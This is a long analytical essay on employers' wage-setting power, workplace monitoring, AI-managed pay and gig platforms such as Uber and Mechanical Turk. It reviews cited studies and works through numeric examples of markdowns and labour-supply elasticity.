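The wage needed to secure effort may also be so high that it attracts more applicants than the firm wants to hire. With a constant η, that wage is (1 + η) times the premium. If η is 2 and better monitoring lowers the premium from $5 to $4, the wage falls from $15 to $12. Workers lose a fifth of their pay, but there is no markdown before or after, because the firm hires until the last worker hired adds output worth the wage. In these conditions, a fall in pay after a firm adopts monitoring software would not come from a wider markdown.

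### What monitored workers do

Good evidence supports the theory's assumption that pay affects effort. Caldwell and colleagues cite a study by Emanuel and Harrington in which a higher starting wage at a large warehousing firm raised productivity and reduced turnover. Evidence that employers pay less once they can see effort is much harder to find, because most experiments on monitoring measure performance rather than pay.

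Kala and Lyons (2025), in *The Effects of Digital Surveillance and Managerial Clarity on Performance*, ran a randomised trial in an online labour market. They divided workers into high and low performers, then varied digital surveillance and whether workers got an explanation for it based on their own productivity. Surveillance had no significant effect on performance on average, but output fell when workers got no such explanation for its presence or removal. A 2025 review by König, described in Scientific American, also found little sign that electronic surveillance improves performance.

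These results count against the claim, made by companies that sell surveillance, that it raises output, but they do not refute the argument about wages. Someone who already earns enough to have a reason not to slack will not work harder under surveillance. The theory predicts that the employer could then cut that person's pay and still get the same effort. Testing this would require an experiment that changed the monitoring and tracked what employers paid afterwards.

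Workers may also respond to more than the risk of dismissal. *When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026) summarises a call-centre experiment by Nagin and colleagues in which some workers behaved like "rational cheaters", adjusting strategically to monitoring much as the theory assumes. But it also cites the economist Bruno Frey's 1993 argument that monitoring can reduce effort by weakening workers' own motivation. Lecture notes from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, *Ideology & Exploitation* (2008), make a related objection to later work by Bowles and Herbert Gintis. According to the notes, people also work because they accept the employer's authority or think they are getting a fair deal, and an employer that relies on threats alone has to spend heavily on surveillance.

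Monitoring can make a job less attractive even when it has nothing to do with discipline. Nikolova, in *Let Me Check on You*, asked 2,172 Dutch adults to evaluate hypothetical jobs that differed only in who supervised health and safety. They expected less satisfaction and less meaningful work from jobs with AI monitoring, whether or not a human also supervised. In the California Labor Lab's *The Impacts of Electronic Monitoring on Worker Mental Health*, 56% of electronically monitored American workers report feeling stressed at work, compared with 40% of others. Some of that gap may exist because employers monitor jobs that were already stressful.

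If workers dislike being watched, an employer may have to raise pay to keep them. Suppose tracking is as unpleasant as losing $3 an hour. In the combined model with an η of 2, the employer does best to raise the wage by $1, and the workers bear the other $2. To cancel the $2 wage cut in the table, tracking would have to be as unpleasant as losing $6 an hour. The wage would then be unchanged, and the workers would be $6 an hour worse off.

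Employers may also use the software to demand harder work. Suppose perfect monitoring comes with a faster pace that raises the marginal revenue product from $24 to $27 and the cost of effort from $2 to $3. The wage rises by 33 cents, from $18.67 under weak monitoring to $19, but the cost of effort rises by $1, so workers are 67 cents an hour worse off. Workers can therefore lose from tracking software even if their pay rises after an employer installs it.

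### Pay by results and contracting out

An employer that can measure output cheaply has less need to threaten workers with dismissal, because it can pay for the output directly. *Asymmetric Information in Wage Contracts* (2026) describes firms as more likely to pay fixed wages when measuring output is expensive, and more likely to pay by output when tracking working time is expensive. A scanner that counts parcels should therefore encourage piece rates and bonuses, while software that only checks whether people are at their desks should encourage hourly wages.

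Evidence from Switzerland fits the first half of this view. *Digital technologies and performance incentives* (2024) finds that firms using digital technologies made more use of performance incentives. These technologies can replace workers, leaving fewer people to motivate, but they also make performance easier to measure, and that effect was usually stronger. The estimates adjust statistically for differences between firms but do not come from an experiment. They cover how firms pay, so they cannot show whether workers ended up with more or less money.

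Better monitoring might also lower pay by changing who the employer is. OnLabor's *How Surveillance Capitalism Disempowers the Working Class* points out that the difficulty of supervising outsiders used to be a reason to hire people as employees. If software can supervise contractors and franchisees just as well, that reason disappears. Employers could gain from this because, according to Caldwell and colleagues, fairness norms make it awkward for a high-wage company to pay its cleaners or canteen staff much less than everyone else, and outsourcing their jobs avoids the problem. The cleaners' pay would then fall, even if their η stayed the same, because the company would no longer have to treat them as colleagues of its better-paid staff.

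### Lower pay from an AI manager

Fairness norms might also weaken if workers resent a pay cut less when software decides on it. Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, tested this with 382 players of the video game Minecraft. Each player had three ten-minute attempts to make an iron pickaxe while the manager's character watched. After each attempt, the manager rated the player as a beginner (no pay), intermediate (20 cents) or advanced (50 cents).

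The researchers randomly assigned workers to four kinds of manager. The first was a skilled human player, and the second was a human who received an AI system's recommendation. The third was that AI system alone, which rated workers by rules about how fast they progressed. The fourth was a different AI system, a decision tree trained on other people's ratings of gameplay videos.

| Manager | Average pay per attempt | Rated advanced | Motivation compared with a human manager |
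|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 29 cents | 46% | – |
| Human with AI advice | 26 cents | 31% | No clear difference |
| Rule-based AI | 18 cents | 1% | No clear difference |
| Decision-tree AI | 11 cents | 1% | Lower |

Before they started, 31% of the workers described themselves as advanced. Under human managers, workers felt much less fairly treated when they were rated below their own assessment. This reaction was weaker under the rule-based AI, and workers there felt about as fairly treated on average as those under human managers, despite earning roughly 40% less. Workers under the decision-tree AI earned about 60% less, and their motivation and sense of fairness both fell. Dong and colleagues suggest that people see software as impartial and so do not take a low rating as disrespect, but that their tolerance has limits.

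The finding on motivation is weaker than the paper's title implies. The estimated effect of the rule-based AI was −0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.20 to 0.05. The researchers count the decision-tree AI's estimated effect of −0.14 as a fall in motivation. That value lies within the rule-based AI's interval, so the rule-based AI may have reduced motivation just as much.

All four groups worked under observation, so the experiment compares managers rather than levels of monitoring. It lasted only about 40 minutes and measured how motivated people said they were, not whether they would quit over low pay, so it cannot show whether AI management changes η. If the muted reaction is real, it would let employers make more use of the monopsony power they already have, because a pay cut would reduce workers' effort less.

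The workers in the experiment also could not talk to each other, so they had no way to find out that people with human managers were earning more. In ordinary workplaces, such comparisons matter a lot. Caldwell and colleagues cite a study of a national retailer in which workers' decisions to quit depended strongly on what close coworkers earned and only weakly on how their own pay compared with the market wage. They also cite research in village labour markets, where people accepted lower wages when they received the offer in private than when others could hear it.

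## The view that platforms give workers more choice, and that technology rarely shifts the balance

A driver who dislikes the pay on one app can switch to another or go home at any time. Supporters of gig platforms think this freedom is worth more to workers than anything the companies gain from their data. Some economists who study monopsony power doubt that software will shift the balance of power between employers and workers much in either direction, and they point out that economists once expected the internet to do so.

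### More ways to respond to a pay cut

Caldwell and colleagues split η into three parts, one for each way people respond when a firm cuts its pay. Some stop working, some move to a rival, and some no longer notice the job because of its lower wage. Platforms could plausibly strengthen at least the first two responses. Drivers who choose their own hours can work less without quitting. Joining a second platform is easier than applying for a second job, and if both apps show the pay before a driver accepts a trip, the driver can compare offers.

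Suppose a platform that cuts pay by 1% loses 0.5% of its hours from drivers who stay at home and 1.5% from drivers who switch. Then η is 2, and if an hour brings in $24, the platform's most profitable wage is $16. If multi-apping raises the loss from switching to 4%, η rises to 4.5 and the most profitable wage to $19.64.

Workers who readily adjust their hours do not necessarily switch companies readily. Caldwell and Oehlsen (2021), in *Gender Differences in Labor Supply*, ran field experiments that measured the two responses separately. Women's willingness to work responded twice as strongly as men's to market-wide changes in pay, but the experiments showed no sign of a similar gap in switching when one firm's relative pay changed. The argument that platforms give workers more choice therefore needs evidence on switching. It would be seriously weakened if drivers with two apps moved few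 of their hours to the other company when only one cut its pay.

### What flexible hours were worth to Uber drivers

The best-known estimate of the benefit to workers comes from *The Value of Flexible Work* (Chen, Rossi, Chevalier and Oehlsen, 2019), which used hourly records of nearly 200,000 drivers on UberX, Uber's standard service, from September 2015 to April 2016. Uber supplied the data, Oehlsen worked there, and Chen had earlier led the company's economic research.

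The method treats each hour as a decision about whether to work. A driver who works on Friday evening for about $20 an hour, but stays at home on Tuesday morning when the pay is the same, has a higher reservation wage on Tuesday morning. From many such choices, Chen and his co-authors could estimate how each driver's reservation wage varied over the week and how much it changed unpredictably, as it might if a child fell ill. They then calculated drivers' surplus over their reservation wages, and what it would have been under less flexible schedules at the same pay.

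Drivers' surplus was more than twice as large under Uber's arrangement as under the less flexible ones. Without the flexibility, they would have cut their hours by more than two thirds. The Heritage Foundation's *The Value of Flexible Work Is Higher Than You May Think* uses the research to argue against new regulation of gig work. It puts the surplus at 38% to 50% of earnings, or $150 a week for the average driver, and calls all of it the value of flexibility. If drivers would have kept just under half the surplus in less flexible work, flexibility accounts for a little over half of the $150, which is still a lot of money for a part-time driver.

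The comparison also holds pay constant. An employer that imposed fixed shifts and lost two thirds of its drivers' hours would have to raise pay, so the calculation compares flexible work with a job that few employers could fill at that wage. The method also assumes that drivers know roughly what an hour will earn them. Some drivers in Dubal's fieldwork could not say whether they had made or lost money, and they might have driven on evenings when, with better information, they would have stayed home.

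The benefits also differ between drivers. In related work with an Uber economist, Chen, Chevalier and colleagues estimated the level and variability of each driver's reservation wage separately. Drivers who respond strongly to higher pay give the platform flexibility by working when demand is high, and they earn more than average. Those whose reservation wages vary most over time, for instance because of irregular commitments, benefit from being able to choose when they work. An average surplus is a poor guide to the benefit for a full-time driver who needs the income every week and has less use for flexible hours.

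These figures describe drivers' pay in 2015 and 2016, before Uber changed how it set fares. Later pay cuts can reduce the surplus even if drivers' hours remain flexible. For a driver whose surplus is 40% of earnings, a 10% pay cut removes a quarter of that surplus if the driver works the same hours. Researchers would need to repeat the calculation on recent records to know whether drivers still gain as much.

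### How flexible hours can give a platform room to cut pay

The freedom to choose one's hours can give an employer power over pay, just as a short commute or a pleasant supervisor can. How much workers gain from flexible hours depends on who sets them. *Firm concentration and job design* (2023) cites experiments in which workers valued flexible schedules when they controlled them, and suggests that the kind of flexibility on offer probably depends on the relative bargaining power of workers and employers.

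Suppose that an hour of driving brings a platform $18 before it pays the driver, that ordinary jobs with fixed shifts pay $18 an hour, and that no other platform lets people choose their hours. Drivers value that choice at anywhere from nothing to $8 an hour, spread evenly across the range. The platform earns most by paying $14 an hour, which attracts the half of drivers who value the choice at $4 or more. If the values ran up to $16 instead, the platform would earn most by paying $10, and half of drivers would still accept.

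| | Choice of hours worth up to $8 | Choice of hours worth up to $16 |
|---|---|---|
| Most profitable wage | $14 | $10 |
| Share of drivers who accept | 50% | 50% |
| Drivers' average surplus per hour | $2 | $4 |
| Surplus as a share of pay | 14% | 40% |
| Markdown | $4 | $8 |
| η | 3.5 | 1.25 |

When drivers value flexibility more, the platform pays them $4 an hour less, yet they gain twice as much from it. The markdown also doubles. A large surplus for workers is therefore not evidence against monopsony power, and in simple models a larger surplus accompanies more monopsony power. If η is the same at every wage, workers' average surplus is exactly 1/(1 + η) of their pay, so a surplus of 40% corresponds to an η of 1.5 and a surplus of 10% to an η of 9. This formula is too crude to estimate Uber's η from the value of flexible hours, but it shows why the Heritage Foundation's figure cannot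 settle the argument about wages.

The platform's power in this example comes from differences between drivers. If all drivers valued the choice of hours at exactly $8, all would drive for $10 and all would leave if the platform paid a cent less. Pay would be low, but the platform could not cut it further. Caldwell and colleagues make a related point about individual bargaining, where the spread of workers' outside options affects both η and the gains the two sides divide.

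If a second platform offered equally flexible hours, drivers could leave the first without giving up flexibility, and competition for them would push pay back towards $18. Whether flexible work strengthens or weakens workers' position depends mostly on whether they have another flexible job to go to, so multi-apping is very important to the case for platforms. A bonus for completing a set number of trips in a week on one app would discourage multi-apping, because a driver who split the week between two apps might earn neither company's bonus.

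### Who gained on a freelance platform

*Who Benefits from Online Gig Economy Platforms* (Stanton and Thomas, 2025) studies a freelance platform where workers named their own hourly rate for jobs such as programming, writing and administrative support, whereas ride-hailing companies set the price of a trip. The platform supplied records of 170,556 hourly jobs posted between January 2008 and June 2010, with more than 4.4 million applications from 192,627 people. The paper's sample postings come from oDesk, which later became part of Upwork. Most jobs crossed a border, usually with a client in a rich country hiring a worker in a poorer one.

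Stanton and Thomas estimate that successful applicants bid on average 28% more than the least they would accept, even though some 16,600 people applied each month for 5,600 jobs and only 1,100 of them got work. To measure how clients responded to higher bids, Stanton and Thomas relied partly on exchange rates, which change what a dollar is worth to a worker in India or Russia without changing the worker's skills. On average, a bid one percent higher reduced an applicant's chance of getting the job by 4.84%. By the mirror image of the markdown rule, an applicant facing that response does best to ask for 4.84/3.84 times the least they would accept, or 26% more. The 28% estimate comes from the full model, which allows for different kinds of client.

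These workers earned $1.97 an hour above their costs of $7.08, and clients gained $2.27, so workers received 46% of the combined gain. Workers were protected because clients saw applicants as quite different from one another and considered only about 18 before deciding, usually the first to apply. If clients had considered everyone, the workers' estimated surplus would have been $1.53 an hour.

The 46% leaves out the platform, which charged a 10% fee, or about $1.14 an hour. Stanton and Thomas did not know the platform's costs, but if the whole fee had been profit, the workers' share of the total would have been about 37%. The study measures freelancers' power over their clients and takes the fee as given, so it cannot show whether the platform had power over the freelancers.

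The gains were also very unevenly spread. Anyone could join, but only 8% of the people who applied for work during those 30 months ever got any. If each application took five minutes, the average applicant's surplus for the whole period was about $10 after accounting for the time spent applying.

Stanton and Thomas surveyed 113 workers in 2023 to check whether results from such an early period still held. All had found work on the platform before. Their pay on their last hourly job had been 24% above the least they would have accepted, or 38% after adjusting the sample to be more representative. When they looked back after finishing the job, the gap was about 15%, presumably because the work was more demanding than they expected. The survey supports the view that experienced freelancers still charge more than their minimum, but it is small and excludes workers who never got a first job.

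Platforms have since added algorithms that recommend workers to clients. Stanton and Thomas think the algorithms probably reduce the number of applicants a client considers and strengthen the position of those who remain. Workers who are filtered out would lose, and a platform that decides whom clients see could use that control to its own advantage.

### Employment rules on the freelance platform

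The study's most quoted result comes from Stanton and Thomas's simulation of a 10% tax on hiring, similar to the payroll taxes that American employers pay. In the simulation, workers' bids rise by almost 9%, because the model includes the tax in the bid, and clients fill about a quarter fewer of the jobs they post. Clients who have never hired successfully are less likely to come back, and high bids also discourage clients who have hired successfully. Job postings by experienced clients fall by 67%. Workers' total surplus falls by 59%, or by 37% if the government gives them all the tax revenue.

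The result depends almost entirely on the fall in postings. If the number of jobs were fixed, workers who received the revenue would be 16% better off, and they would still gain about 12% if high bids did not discourage clients from posting again. The simulation also keeps the platform's fee and matching system unchanged, although a company losing that much business would probably change both.

The result does not carry over easily to drivers and couriers. A client who wants a website can hire abroad or do without, whereas a passenger in Chicago needs a driver in Chicago. More importantly, freelancers in this model already charge more than their costs, so raising their rates can only reduce hiring. But where a platform sets pay below marginal revenue product, a moderate wage floor can raise both pay and employment. Evidence that drivers lost more income from reduced work than they gained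 from a wage floor would support the platforms' case against regulation much more directly than a simulation of freelance programming.

### What the internet did to the job market

In 2000 the economist Alan Krueger wrote that the internet was rapidly changing how workers and employers found each other, with significant implications for pay. Stevenson (2009), in *The Internet and Job Search*, quotes him as one of many who speculated about this change. Autor (2001), in *Wiring the Labor Market*, also expected benefits, but probably not uniform ones. If workers could see every vacancy, employers who underpaid them should quickly lose them. Caldwell and colleagues recall in their review that some economists expected search frictions, the difficulty of finding out about other jobs, to disappear. But these frictions proved "stubbornly persistent", and Caldwell and colleagues warn against assuming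 that the latest technology will fundamentally alter the balance of power.

Early evidence suggested that searching online helped workers change jobs, but it did not separate the effect of the internet from the effect of looking for work. By 2003, 77% of online job seekers already had a job. Stevenson found that employed Americans who searched for jobs online were more likely than others to have left their employer a month later. But people who look for work are more likely to leave whether they use a website or a newspaper.

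Norway offers a better test because the government, with limited funding, brought broadband to different municipalities at different times. *The Internet, Search Frictions and Aggregate Unemployment* (Bhuller, Ferraro and colleagues, 2023) compares municipalities before and after broadband arrived. Firms filled vacancies 9% faster and had 13% fewer failed attempts to hire. Unemployed people found work slightly more often and started on wages 6% higher. But there was no detectable change in job switching or wage growth among people who already had jobs.

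The finding that matters most for an employer's power over its existing staff is that broadband did not make workers visibly quicker to leave for a better job. Bhuller and colleagues suggest this may be partly because workers had found more suitable jobs and so had less reason to move. Broadband may still have improved workers' outside options a little, since losing a job became less costly.

The shortage of workers in the United States after the pandemic increased competition between employers more than broadband had in Norway. Caldwell and colleagues cite research on this unusually tight labour market, in which workers quit more often, responded more strongly to differences in pay, and moved to better-paying firms.

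The history is a limited guide. According to the same review, economists know little about how η has changed even in recent decades, so nobody can say with confidence that the internet did not change it. The internet's effects may also have come slowly. Bhuller and colleagues cite an early study in which people who searched online stayed unemployed longer, and a later one in which online search was associated with 25% shorter unemployment. The software that schedules and rates staff also differs from the internet in that usually only the employer controls it, whereas workers and employers could both use the internet.

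Caldwell and colleagues expect technology to change how firms use their power, so falling wages alone would not refute the view that technology rarely shifts the balance. Stronger evidence against it could come from comparing firms that adopted management software at different times for unrelated reasons. If workers at firms with the software became much less likely to leave over pay than workers at firms that had not yet adopted it, and the difference lasted, the software would have shifted the balance.

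### Software that predicts who will quit

An employer that knows who is about to leave can save money on raises. Suppose a firm has 100 workers on $16 an hour and five of them will leave unless they get $18. Raising everyone's pay costs $200 an hour, while raising only those five workers' pay costs $10 and leaves the other 95 at $16.

Products for this purpose have existed for years. hiQ Labs, founded in 2012, collected public LinkedIn profiles and, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Ninth Circuit Provides Path Forward for Web Scraping of Public Data* (2022), told employers which of their staff were at greatest risk of being recruited away. LinkedIn tried to stop hiQ from collecting the profiles. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, an American appeals court, accepted at an early stage of the case that hiQ had no viable way to stay in business without them.

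Rival firms can read the same profiles. Caldwell and colleagues note that technology may help other firms contact and poach workers, just as it helps employers predict who will leave. If rivals approached the 95 workers whom the software had not flagged, the firm would soon have to raise their pay too.

Recruitment of this kind has grown. In *Hunting for talent*, Black, Hasan and Koning (2024) surveyed 10,000 American workers and found that the share hired through recruiting rose from 4.9% in 1991 to 14.3% in 2022. Using online job advertisements, they also found that firms' demand for recruiters who could search the internet for people not looking for a job rose by 50% between 2010 and 2020. The increase doesn't prove that η rose, but we would expect it if employers had found it easier to reach each other's staff.

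The workers who benefit are mostly not those whom algorithmic management affects most. Hiring through recruiters is more common among skilled workers and people with LinkedIn profiles. *Black Holes and Purple Squirrels* describes recruiters using LinkedIn to approach people who already have jobs about specialised and supervisory positions, while advertising low-skilled work on large job boards and waiting for applications. A warehouse worker's employer may have a detailed record of her speed and attendance, but a rival warehouse cannot see it and is unlikely to approach her. Some platforms and temp agencies may also forbid their clients to hire workers directly, though Caldwell and colleagues say nobody yet knows how common such contracts are.

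## How much wage-setting power gig platforms have

Randomizing pay offers is the cleanest way to measure η, and it is easier to do on gig platforms than in most workplaces. Economists have done it with people who do small online tasks and with Uber drivers. Both groups can stop working whenever they like, so one might expect η to be high.

### Small tasks on Mechanical Turk

Amazon Mechanical Turk is a website where companies and researchers, known as requesters, post small tasks such as labelling an image, often for a few cents. Workers can see all the tasks in one place and choose among them. Even so, *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (Dube, Jacobs and colleagues, 2020) estimates a labour supply elasticity (η) of only about 0.1, which implies that requesters have considerable power to set pay. This suggests that monopsony power does not come mainly from the difficulty of finding another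 job.

They reanalysed five experiments that had varied pay at random. In two of them, workers who had just finished a short task could do more of the same for a bonus. One included more than 5,000 offers of between 5 and 15 cents for marking up pages of the 1850 US census, and the implied η was between 0.05 and 0.12. An older, smaller experiment paid 10 to 25 cents for transcribing text, and the implied η was about 0.2.

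The other three experiments measured how pay affects recruitment, which is harder because workers on the site can normally see what everyone else is offered. The researchers first posted a simple task that asked people whether they wanted to hear about future work. They then divided those who said yes into groups and showed each group a task that nobody else could see. In one experiment, three groups of 600 workers were offered 3, 4 or 5 cents to classify an Amazon review. In those groups, 357, 351 and 371 workers accepted, respectively, so paying two thirds more attracted only 4% more workers.

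The average η across all five experiments was 0.14, with more weight given to the more precise estimates. Dube and colleagues also collected records of nearly 645,000 batches of tasks and checked whether better-paid batches filled faster. After using machine learning to adjust for differences between the tasks, they estimated η at 0.08.

At an η of 0.14, the basic markdown rule gives a wage of 12% of marginal revenue product. A requester would pay this share if it fully used its wage-setting power, but nobody measured what the tasks were worth to requesters, so the actual share is unknown. The experiments also tested only how workers reacted to a single offer. Someone already looking at a 3-cent task may not think another cent is worth searching for, but might avoid a requester who always paid badly, especially since workers share information about requesters in online forums.

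The low estimates still count against the idea that putting every job on one website makes a labour market competitive. Tasks on Mechanical Turk are easy to find but hard to compare, because they differ in length, dullness and how reliably the requester approves payment, and workers cannot sort them by hourly pay.

The requesters hold the wage-setting power in these experiments. Dube and colleagues suggest that Amazon may also have market power, which would let it neglect features that help workers compare tasks, but they did not measure that power. Ride-hailing platforms set the terms of pay themselves, unlike the freelance site that Stanton and Thomas studied.

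### Uber drivers with and without Lyft

When Uber pays more and a driver spends more hours on its app, the extra hours may be additional work or hours moved from a rival such as Lyft. Caldwell and Oehlsen (2018), in *Monopsony and the Gender Wage Gap*, separated the two by comparing drivers who could work for Lyft with drivers who could not. Drivers in Houston could not in the spring of 2017, because Lyft did not operate there. In Boston, Uber accepted cars from 2001 or later but Lyft required 2004 or later, so drivers with the oldest cars could work only for Uber.

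Randomly chosen drivers received an offer to drive for a week without paying Uber's fee, which raised their hourly earnings by 25% to 39%. About 60% accepted. A 10% increase in pay raised hours on Uber by 8.4% among drivers without access to Lyft and by 12.8% among those with access, probably because some drivers moved hours from Lyft to Uber. The gap was widest among drivers aged 35 or under, whose hours rose by 5.3% without access to Lyft and 13.9% with it.

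*Outside Options and Labor Supply* (Caldwell and Oehlsen 2026), a new version of the research, estimates a larger effect of competition. Access to one rival platform nearly doubles η, from roughly 0.5 to roughly 1, and cuts the implied markdown from 68% of marginal revenue product to about 50%. If an hour of driving brings in $24, the platform's most profitable wage rises from about $7.70 to $12. This is good evidence that multi-apping limits a platform's power, as supporters of gig work argue, but a large markdown remains even when drivers have a second app.

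One reason may be that many drivers make little use of the second app. Some choose one company at the start of a session, while others leave both apps on and take the first trip they are offered. Caldwell and Oehlsen calculate that a driver who spends 40% of the time waiting could earn a third more by halving that wait. They cite a popular drivers' blog's estimate that three quarters of drivers work for both companies, but also cite research showing that Uber drivers get 93% of their ride-hailing earnings from Uber. Measuring competition between platforms only by how many apps drivers have would therefore overstate it.

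The 2018 version also reports "firm substitution" elasticities of 2.7 for men and 4.0 for women. These measure how fast drivers' hours on other platforms shrink when Uber pays more, not Uber's η. If those hours are 7% of the total, a 4% fall in them adds 0.3% to hours on Uber. The estimates are also too imprecise to rule out no switching. The comparison between drivers with and without access to Lyft is more informative.

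That comparison also has weaknesses, since it relies partly on differences between two cities, and people with old cars may differ from other drivers in how they respond to pay. The experiments also raised pay rather than cutting it, and only for a week. Drivers might put off other plans to take advantage of a good week, so the estimate could overstate the response to a lasting change. It could also understate that response, because a week gives people little time to join another platform or find another job, and the experiments included only people who already drove for Uber.

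Uber supplied the data for this research too. Caldwell and Oehlsen say nobody reviewed the 2026 paper before its release except to check for confidential information, and its findings are not very flattering to the company.

### How a platform uses its power

At the time of these experiments, Uber did not set an hourly wage. It set the fare and its take rate, the share of the passenger's payment that it kept. Fisher (2025), in *Monopsony Power in the Gig Economy*, builds a model of ride-hailing on a simple identity:

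hourly earnings = fare per hour of travel × driver's share × fraction of time with a passenger

Uber drivers in the United States earned about $14.70 an hour around 2017, based on Fisher's figures. Passengers paid $43.59 per hour of riding, drivers received 66% of that, and they had a passenger 51% of the time.

If Uber had raised its take rate from 34% to 40% and nothing else had changed, drivers would have earned $13.34 an hour. But some would then have driven less, leaving more passengers for the rest. If the share of time drivers spent with a passenger had risen to 53%, they would have earned $13.86 an hour. A change in the take rate is therefore a poor measure of the change in drivers' earnings.

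In Fisher's model, the platform applies the basic markdown rule to the driver's share of the fare instead of the wage. If Uber had no power over drivers, it would do best to let them keep about 81.5% of the fare, given its costs and how much passengers dislike waiting. Fisher estimates η at 4.27, so the platform multiplies that share by 4.27/5.27 to get 66%. Uber's take rate is therefore 34%, about 15 percentage points above the efficient level, which would maximize the combined gain for Uber, drivers and passengers.

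Fisher concludes that Uber's power lowers drivers' earnings by 15% compared with a competitive market, but that figure is less certain than it looks. In a related calculation, he finds that capping the take rate at the efficient level would raise earnings by 14%, or $2 an hour. He adds percentage changes together, which is accurate only when they are small. Here fares rise by almost half, and the fraction of time drivers have a passenger falls by two thirds. Putting those changes into the identity for hourly earnings would leave drivers with about $9 an hour, less than they earned before the cap. In an exact solution using the same elasticities, fares roughly double and hourly earnings rise by about 9%.

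### Why passengers do not benefit

In Fisher's model, the platform does not pass its savings on labour to passengers, because lower fares would attract more passengers, lengthen waits and lead some of the new passengers to give up. The platform chooses the fare that earns it the most from passengers, and since that fare does not depend on η, it keeps what it saves on drivers. Passengers even lose a little, because the high take rate discourages people from driving and makes waits longer. Fisher points out that harm to both sides of a market matters in American competition law.

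The harm to passengers is probably small if Fisher's other estimates are right. He finds that Uber faces strong competition for passengers, who can take a bus, walk or use their own car. With these alternatives, passengers lose little when a ride becomes slightly worse. Drivers have fewer alternatives because, as he notes, few other jobs let people choose their hours so freely.

### How far to trust the estimate

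Fisher did not observe drivers leaving after a pay cut. He assumed that Uber had chosen its fare and take rate to maximise profit, then worked out what η would have made those choices sensible. Because he finds so much competition for passengers, nearly all of the gap between Uber's take rate and its costs must come from power over drivers. The estimate of η is therefore very sensitive to both figures:

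| Uber's costs as a share of the fare | η if the take rate is 39% | η if it is 34% | η if it is 29% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 2.36 | 3.23 | 4.39 |
| 18% | 2.92 | 4.27 | 6.37 |
| 23% | 3.84 | 6.31 | 11.63 |

An η of 11.63 would mean little wage-setting power, but Fisher considers the combination of high costs and a low take rate that produces it implausible. He also tested the model on a 2021 rule that raised minimum pay for Seattle drivers' time with passengers. The model predicted an 11% fall in overall hourly earnings, and Uber reported a 10% fall. This match is encouraging, but it is only weak evidence about η, because most of the predicted fall comes from passengers' reaction to higher fares.

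Hall, Horton and Knoepfle (2023), in *Ride-Sharing Markets Re-Equilibrate*, found that after Uber raised fares, drivers at first earned more per hour and began to work longer hours. They then spent less of their time carrying passengers, and their hourly earnings returned to about the old level in roughly two months. In an earlier version, *Labor Market Equilibration*, the economists took this as a sign that the supply of drivers to ride-hailing is highly elastic. If they are right, Uber has little power to set wages, because workers should respond at least as strongly to one company's pay as to pay across the whole market.

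Fisher uses the same fare experiments but explains the result differently. In his model, earnings fall back mainly because higher fares drive passengers away, which can happen even if drivers are fairly slow to respond. He also argues that time online is a bad measure of work for Uber, since a driver can leave the app on at home or while waiting for a Lyft trip. Settling the disagreement would require knowing during how many of the extra hours drivers were available for Uber trips, which Uber's own records do not show.

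The time workers have to respond also matters when comparing the estimates:

| Evidence | Who has the power | Time to respond | η | Wage as a share of marginal revenue product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk experiments | Requesters | One offer | 0.14 | 12% |
| Uber drivers without access to Lyft | Uber | One week | About 0.5 | 32% |
| Uber drivers with access to Lyft | Uber | One week | About 1 | 50% |
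| Fisher's model | Uber | Long run | 4.27 | 81% |

The last column applies the basic rule and, in Fisher's case, leaves out the later changes in fares and waiting. If Uber's η of 1 after a week more than tripled in the long run, as η did in the study by Bassier and Manning that Caldwell and colleagues cite, it would be above 3, not far from Fisher's estimate. Bassier and Manning studied a different labour market, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

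The Mechanical Turk experiments gave workers the least time to respond, so the table does not prove that requesters there have more power than Uber. The table also does not cover food delivery. Fisher suggests that delivery platforms may have similar power to ride-hailing platforms in the same city if that power comes from a shortage of other flexible work, but he did not estimate the power of delivery platforms.

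### Whether software increased the power

Fisher's figures date from about 2017, before Uber introduced its newer pay system. Drivers then generally received a fixed percentage of a fare based on time and distance. Uber already used software to run its marketplace, so the figures also do not describe a company without algorithmic management. They are evidence that a platform had power over its drivers' pay, but they cannot show that algorithmic management increased that power.

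Applying Fisher's method to recent data would not be enough to show whether Uber's power has increased, because the method infers η from the take rate. If the take rate rose from 34% to 39% while Uber's costs stayed at 18% of the fare, the estimate of η would fall from 4.27 to 2.92, which would look like an increase in power. But the take rate could also rise this much if drivers remained just as ready to leave and Uber stopped holding back from using power it already had.

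Better evidence could come from a platform that introduced a new pay or dispatch system in some cities earlier than in others, for reasons unrelated to the local supply of drivers. Researchers could vary pay at random in both groups of cities, before and after the change, and follow drivers for several months. They would also need to record the drivers' hours on rival apps to see whether drivers had become slower to switch.

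If η fell from 4 to 3 in the cities with the new system and stayed at 4 elsewhere, the system would have increased the platform's monopsony power. For an hour of work that brings in $24, the most profitable wage would drop from $19.20 to $18. If pay fell by the same amount but η stayed at 4 everywhere, the platform would have gained no monopsony power.

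## What happened to drivers' pay when Uber let an algorithm set it

In 2022 Uber began replacing American drivers' fixed rates with offers that an algorithm sets for each trip, and in 2023 it did much the same in Britain. No published study appears to have measured η before and after the change, but researchers and campaigners have collected drivers' records from both periods. Based on these records, they claim that drivers' pay fell, that Uber's share of fares rose, and that Uber tailors its offers to individual drivers. Any of these claims could be true without the others. For instance, if passengers paid more and drivers earned the same, Uber's share would rise without any fall in pay.

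### From fixed rates to upfront offers

Uber used to pay American drivers mainly by a trip's miles and minutes. The Markup's *Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities* (2022) quotes a driver in Columbus, Ohio, who had averaged about $1 a mile, so he could expect roughly $21 for a 20.9-mile trip. Under the new system, which Uber calls upfront fares, drivers see one amount for the whole trip but not how it was calculated. A receipt from one such trip in Columbus shows that the driver got $14.55 and Uber got $13.49, or 48% of the total.

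Uber used to charge British passengers by distance and time, and took a fixed 20% of the fare, later 25%. It introduced a new system in London in February 2023 and elsewhere over the following months, according to Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*. The passenger's fare and the driver's pay now vary separately, depending on the route, the time, the chance that someone will cancel and other factors that Uber has not disclosed.

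According to Worker Info Exchange International's *Has Uber's dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?*, Uber began fixing British prices before each trip in 2020 and only later made its own share variable. Comparing pay before and after February 2023 therefore misses any effect of the first change.

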